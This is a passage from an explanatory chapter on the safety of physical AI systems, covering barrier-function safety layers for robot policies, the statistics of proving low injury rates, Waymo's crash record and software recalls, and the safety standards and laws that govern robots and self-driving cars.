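A safety layer can prevent a collision but leave the robot unable to finish its task. If someone stands between the kitchen robot and the sink, the barrier function in the earlier example holds the robot 0.5 m from the person while the policy keeps commanding it to drive straight ahead. In Agarwal's tests with stationary objects, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

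The policy needs a way around the obstacle. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds a route that leads the arm back to its task, and reports fewer collisions and more completed tasks than with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO. Agarwal suggests feeding the corrections back to the policy, because otherwise it continues its action chunk as if they had not happened.

Sometimes no allowed command exists. If a person walks toward the kitchen robot and a wall is behind it, the robot can't back away as the barrier function requires. In such cases, Agarwal's program carries out the policy's original action, so the protection disappears when it is most needed. Agarwal therefore doesn't claim a guarantee and recommends adding a safe fallback, which for the kitchen robot could be braking.

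But braking to a stop isn't always safe. Suppose a self-driving car stops in its lane 80 m beyond a bend on a country road. A driver who comes around the bend at 100 km/h, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 97 m to stop, so they would hit the car. Cutting power to a humanoid robot is also unsafe, because it falls over. These machines need a backup maneuver, such as pulling onto the shoulder or crouching, and the monitor can accept an action only if that maneuver will still be possible afterward. Such maneuvers are harder to verify than braking, because the car has to find the shoulder, usually with learned perception, and many walking robots depend on a learned policy for their balance.

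### Hazards that distance doesn't describe

Geometric checks also don't account for what is in a cup. When the kitchen robot brakes at 2 m/s², the surface of the coffee tilts forward by about 11 degrees. In a cup 8 cm wide, the coffee rises by about 8 mm at the front, and sloshing can take it higher. If the cup is nearly full, an emergency stop that prevents a collision could spill hot coffee on the person in front. Braking at 1 m/s² instead halves the rise.

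A builder can add such knowledge to the safety layer as extra limits. While the robot carries a hot drink, for example, it could keep the cup upright, brake more gently and stay 1 m away from people instead of 0.5 m. *Your Model Already Knows* cites work on barrier functions that enforce such meaning-based rules. The robot still has to detect that the drink is hot, and an ordinary camera can't measure temperature. *SafeDojo* (2026) cites two projects, Safe-Night VLA and ThermoAct, that give VLAs heat-sensing input.

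### Training the model to be cautious

A more general reply is to train the policy itself to avoid harm. In one common form, the robot learns by trial and error to

maximize average task reward, while average harm ≤ limit

Hu and colleagues describe SafeVLA as an example of safety training by trial and error, and *SafeDojo* does such training inside a learned simulation of the world. This training lets the model learn from examples that nobody could turn into a distance rule. But the safety limit used in training applies to an average. If every collision counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per task, a robot that makes 200 trips a day can have two collisions a day and still meet the limit. The model may also fail to apply what it learned to situations unlike its training data.

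Huang and colleagues tested how well training prevents collisions without a safety layer. In the sponge task, π0.5 hit the obstacle in every run after ordinary training. After training on varied paths, it avoided familiar obstacles in 80% of runs and unfamiliar ones in 50%. Training on demonstrations of obstacle avoidance gave lower rates, 65% and 35%, but with so few runs the difference may be due to chance. With the safety layer on, both versions avoided every collision. The demonstrations taught paths around objects but did not cover subtler dangers such as hot drinks.

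A third approach applies the barrier function while the model is still generating its actions, so that the obstacle can influence the whole action chunk. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports that this approach avoided collisions in 82.8% of SafeLIBERO episodes and completed 81.6% of the tasks, compared with the 67.5% task success rate that Hu and colleagues reported for AEGIS, which corrects each action only after the model has finished.

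## How builders and regulators establish that a machine is safe enough

Suppose the kitchen robot works for a month with its safety layer on and injures nobody. If every movement has the same small chance p of injuring someone, the chance of getting through n movements without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

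(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies the rule to a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day.

| Record without an injury | Highest possible rate per movement | What that rate means for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 3,333 | 3 injuries a day |
| 30 days | 1 in 100,000 | 1 injury every 10 days |
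| 1 year | 1 in 1.2 million | 3 injuries a year |
| 1 year with 100 robots | 1 in 122 million | 1 injury every 33 years |

Even with the last record, a fleet of 10,000 robots could still cause up to 300 injuries a year. With one injury during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

The rule also assumes that the movements are independent, but 300,000 movements in one kitchen mostly repeat the same few situations. If the danger comes from the room, such as a glass door that the sensors miss, the number of kitchens matters more than the number of movements. Even if a machine has worked in a hundred kitchens without an injury, 3% of kitchens could still contain such a hazard.

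The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, started from the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot show that a car is safe before its release.

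*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the formula above. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet causes no more of them than human drivers do.

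### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest public record of any physical AI system. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crash counts with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

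| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Because there were only three serious crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would fall just short of significance.

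Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same counties. Its own crashes come from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, and the human figures come from police reports and traffic counts. Waymo weights the human figures toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city. For both its own cars and human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing human crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

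Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

How much safer a driverless car appears depends heavily on the human benchmark. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, but that is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix.

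### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and an independent study points in the same direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, examined reports from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers had, over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers had to judge whether an ordinary driver would have reported each crash, and only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes qualified. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

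Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Waymo can rule out newer cars as the main explanation for its lower injury rate. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, it had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than those from recent model years. Robotaxis also have fewer people inside to injure because they drive empty between passengers, but this can't explain the airbag figures, since Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

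The gaps in what the comparison covers are more serious. It leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them. The cities in it get hardly any snow, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. It also combines all the software versions Waymo has used, so it can't show whether the current version is better or worse than the one before it.

### Faults that the averages hid

Those gaps matter because several of Waymo's known faults lie in them. In the US, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to recall the vehicles, even if the remedy is only a software update. Waymo's recalls since late 2025 mostly concern dangerous behavior that had not yet led to a crash and so would not show up in a crash rate.

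In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. A software release had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car that had correctly stopped for a bus could now determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Austin's school district had documented 19 such cases, according to Topka's email for NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Five came after Waymo assured the district that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses load and unload. Waymo declined because it believed its latest fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of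 which already had the new software.

A later case, in January 2026, had a different cause. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No" and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report from NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

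The same thing happened with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which a Waymo car drove into one. Seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day, when cars passed between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo stopped freeway service, updated its software in June and resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 more times between October 1 and November 9. One car also tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting November 11, and Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy yet. A second recall, for cars that didn't stay stopped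 when police directed traffic by hand, already had a remedy.

Waymo says none of the school-bus cases and none of the 11 later closed-lane cases caused a collision, so these faults are compatible with its good crash record. One more serious crash would have lowered Waymo's reduction only from 95% to 93%, so a fault that appears only around school buses could kill a child without noticeably changing the average. The seven cars in one day also show that a fleet's miles aren't independent trials, because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place.

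### The missing record for general-purpose robots

Nobody has published a comparable record for robots that do varied work around people. It would need the number of injuries, the hours the robots spent near people, and a human benchmark. Even for cars, US companies must report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. A human benchmark for a kitchen robot would be hard to find, since people don't file police reports about accidents like a colleague spilling hot coffee.

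The available evidence comes mostly from laboratory trials. In one of the better results, Huang and colleagues recorded no collisions in 240 runs with a safety layer. That result is still consistent with a collision rate of up to 1.2%, which would mean an average of more than two collisions a day for a machine making 200 trips. Rachman and colleagues describe today's more versatile AI robots as still "glitchy".

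A useful record would also have to include any help the robot got from humans. The survey *Physical AI* treats how much a robot depends on assistance as a separate measure from safety. A humanoid that works for a month without injuring anyone provides little evidence about its policy if a remote operator took over at every difficult moment.

### What simulation can show

Simulation makes rare situations common. A builder can divide the robot's work into situations and add up their risks:

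injury rate = f₁ × p₁ + f₂ × p₂ + …

Here f is how often a situation occurs, and p is the chance that the robot injures someone when it does. Suppose a person steps out from behind the open refrigerator five times a day. If the robot gets through 30,000 simulated cases without a collision, p is at most 1 in 10,000, or one collision in 2,000 days of work. A real robot would need 16 years to encounter that many cases.

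But the limit holds only for the simulated refrigerator. If real people move in ways the simulated ones don't, or steam from the kettle blocks the real camera's view, the true p may be far higher. The sum also leaves out every situation nobody thought of.

Deaths are too rare to be a practical measure of safety, so Waymo has used simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo car. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid typical human mistakes. But the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so it can't reveal mistakes that humans rarely make, such as stopping for a school bus and then driving on to get out of its way.

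### Staged release

Tests before release can't fully establish that a machine is safe enough, so builders release machines in stages and monitor the results. Suppose an update gives the kitchen robot a fault that injures someone once in every 1,000 days of work. If all 10,000 robots receive the update at once, about ten people are hurt every day. If only 100 receive it, one person is hurt every ten days on average. But by the rule of three, the builder would then have to wait 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury.

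Near misses give an earlier warning than injuries. If they are 20 times as common, the same 100 robots will probably produce one within a day and a half. The closed-lane cases gave such a warning to Waymo and to California, which acted before anyone was hurt.

Waymo enters a new city with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Regulators can add their own stages. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Staged testing doesn't catch every problem, however. Waymo's cars had driven on California's freeways for years before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and the construction-zone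 recall still followed seven months later.

### Why an update reopens the question

A safety record applies only to the software version that produced it. In the school-bus fault, an existing feature that keeps Waymo's cars from blocking buses caused trouble only after a release changed a different part of the software.

Suppose Waymo wanted to prove a new version safe from its road record alone. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To show that it is no worse than they are, the new version would have to drive about 14 million miles (3/0.21) without a serious crash, which would take three and a half weeks at an assumed four million miles a week. To show that it is no worse than Waymo's own record, it would have to drive about 271 million miles without a serious crash, as many miles as the fleet has driven so far.

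In practice, builders assume that most of the evidence for the old version still applies and test what has changed. They replay recorded drives, repeat simulations and run the new version with a human supervisor. The assumption is easier to justify for hand-written code, where an engineer can trace which functions depend on the changed lines. Retraining a VLA changes many parameters at once, so a robot that has learned to handle mugs better may have become worse at noticing hands. In *Physical AI*, Gao and colleagues therefore separate three steps: training to produce candidate parameters, validating them to decide whether to release them, and deciding separately whether to activate them on a robot.

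### Standards and the questions they answer

Standards organize this evidence. The four in the table come from the car industry or cover driverless vehicles, and each addresses a different question about a machine. The last column applies them to the robotaxi that passes a school bus.

| Standard | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if hardware or software malfunctions? | Could a broken camera hide the bus's stop arm? |
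| ISO 21448 | What if nothing is broken, but the system isn't good enough? | Could the car misjudge whether it is in the way? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Do the data, training and tests of a learned part suit its task? | Did the training data include enough buses with children boarding? |
| UL 4600 | Does the whole argument for the machine's safety hold up? | What if the remote worker gives a wrong answer? |

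ISO 26262 is the oldest of the four. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver could still control the car. These ratings combine into a level from A to D that determines how strict the development has to be. The performance levels of ISO 13849 play a similar role for industrial machines.

A learned model can satisfy every such requirement and still fail to recognize a construction zone. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers this kind of failure, which it calls a functional insufficiency. It sorts driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The builder has to make the known hazardous ones safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The search has no natural end because, as with the rule of three, testing without a failure only puts an upper limit on the risk.

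ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for learned parts, from choosing training data to monitoring after release. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

UL 4600 covers the whole machine and centers on a safety case, a structured argument in which the builder divides a claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the kitchen robot, the top claim might be that it won't seriously injure anyone in an office kitchen. One smaller claim would be that it always brakes in time, based on the brake tests, the sensor's measured failure rate and the assumption that nobody runs toward the robot. Another would cover hot drinks. An assessor can then challenge the weakest claim, for instance by pointing out that children sometimes visit the office and might run toward the robot.

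UL 4600 doesn't require a particular crash rate or number of test miles. This makes it usable for new kinds of machines, but two builders can both follow it and accept different risks. Builders write their own safety cases and have an interest in the conclusion, so the standard calls for an independent assessment. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a software version is ready, and treats crash statistics as a later check on that decision.

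### The law for robots

In the EU, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 20, 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers factory robots and most household robots, but not ordinary cars. The manufacturer must assess the risks, meet a list of safety requirements and declare that the machine complies. For most machines, the manufacturer can do all this without involving an outside body.

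The main exception is for safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, which an independent body must examine. This provision doesn't apply if a laser scanner with fixed rules stops the kitchen robot, even if a VLA chooses every other movement. It may apply if a learned person detector triggers the brakes. The wording can be read either way for a detector that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

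Under the regulation, a physical or digital change counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs new protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a company that installs its own policy on someone else's robot could become legally responsible for the robot's safety.

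The EU's AI Act originally classed many learned safety components of machines as high-risk AI, which added requirements for data, documentation and human oversight from August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments that postpone these requirements to August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendments also bring the treatment of machinery closer to that of cars, where the Act already applied its AI requirements through the industry's own rules. Robot builders will therefore have to comply with the Machinery Regulation from January 2027, before the detailed AI requirements apply.

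The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it introduces through an update. The US has no general approval procedure for robots. Federal agencies set workplace rules and can order recalls of dangerous consumer products, but a company doesn't need a federal license to sell a home robot.

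### The law for automated driving

The US also lets carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but no federal agency approves driving software before its release. NHTSA acts afterward, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. In California, one of the strictest states, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment and can restrict them, as it did in November. Paoletto says Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return to the freeways.

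California also makes companies report their test miles and each time a safety driver took over. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives a total of more than 9 million test miles in a year for all companies. If one company had driven them all without a serious crash, the rule of three would put its rate below 0.33 serious crashes per million miles. That limit is still above the human rate in Waymo's areas.

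The EU, by contrast, requires approval before sale. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle must explain its safety concept, and authorities audit its safety management and test the vehicle. The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Demonstrating this rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.2 billion km at an average of 40 km/h. That is nearly three times Waymo's total, so approval has to rest mainly on other evidence.

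Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison and harder to measure. A United Nations regulation from 2021 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways. Governments have since drafted broader rules for automated driving, which combine audits of the manufacturer, a safety case, tests and reporting after release.

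### How this differs from releasing a digital model

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace a bad version with the previous one within hours. Waymo took eight weeks after the first known school-bus case to update all its cars. Finding the fault and deciding on a fix took more than five weeks, and validating the software and installing it in stages took another two and a half. The gradual rollout was sensible because a hasty repair to a car's software can introduce a new danger.

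But Waymo can also restrict its cars without repairing them. Before it recalled them because they might slow down but not stop on flooded roads, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's reply to the recall. In November, it took the whole fleet off the freeways. An operator that owns its machines and stays connected to them can withdraw a dangerous ability about as easily as a chatbot company can. The machines still need somewhere safe to stop, so a car in traffic is harder to shut down safely than a server.

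Digital models aren't always easy to withdraw either. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the old version. A patch can't undo a password leak or a payment to a fraudster. A fast patch may also fail in digital or physical systems, as the cases after both Waymo remedies show.

Who controls the machine therefore matters as much as whether it moves. A factory can switch off its rented robots in minutes if the supplier finds a fault. If someone buys the kitchen robot and keeps it offline for privacy, its maker can publish a fix but can't install it.
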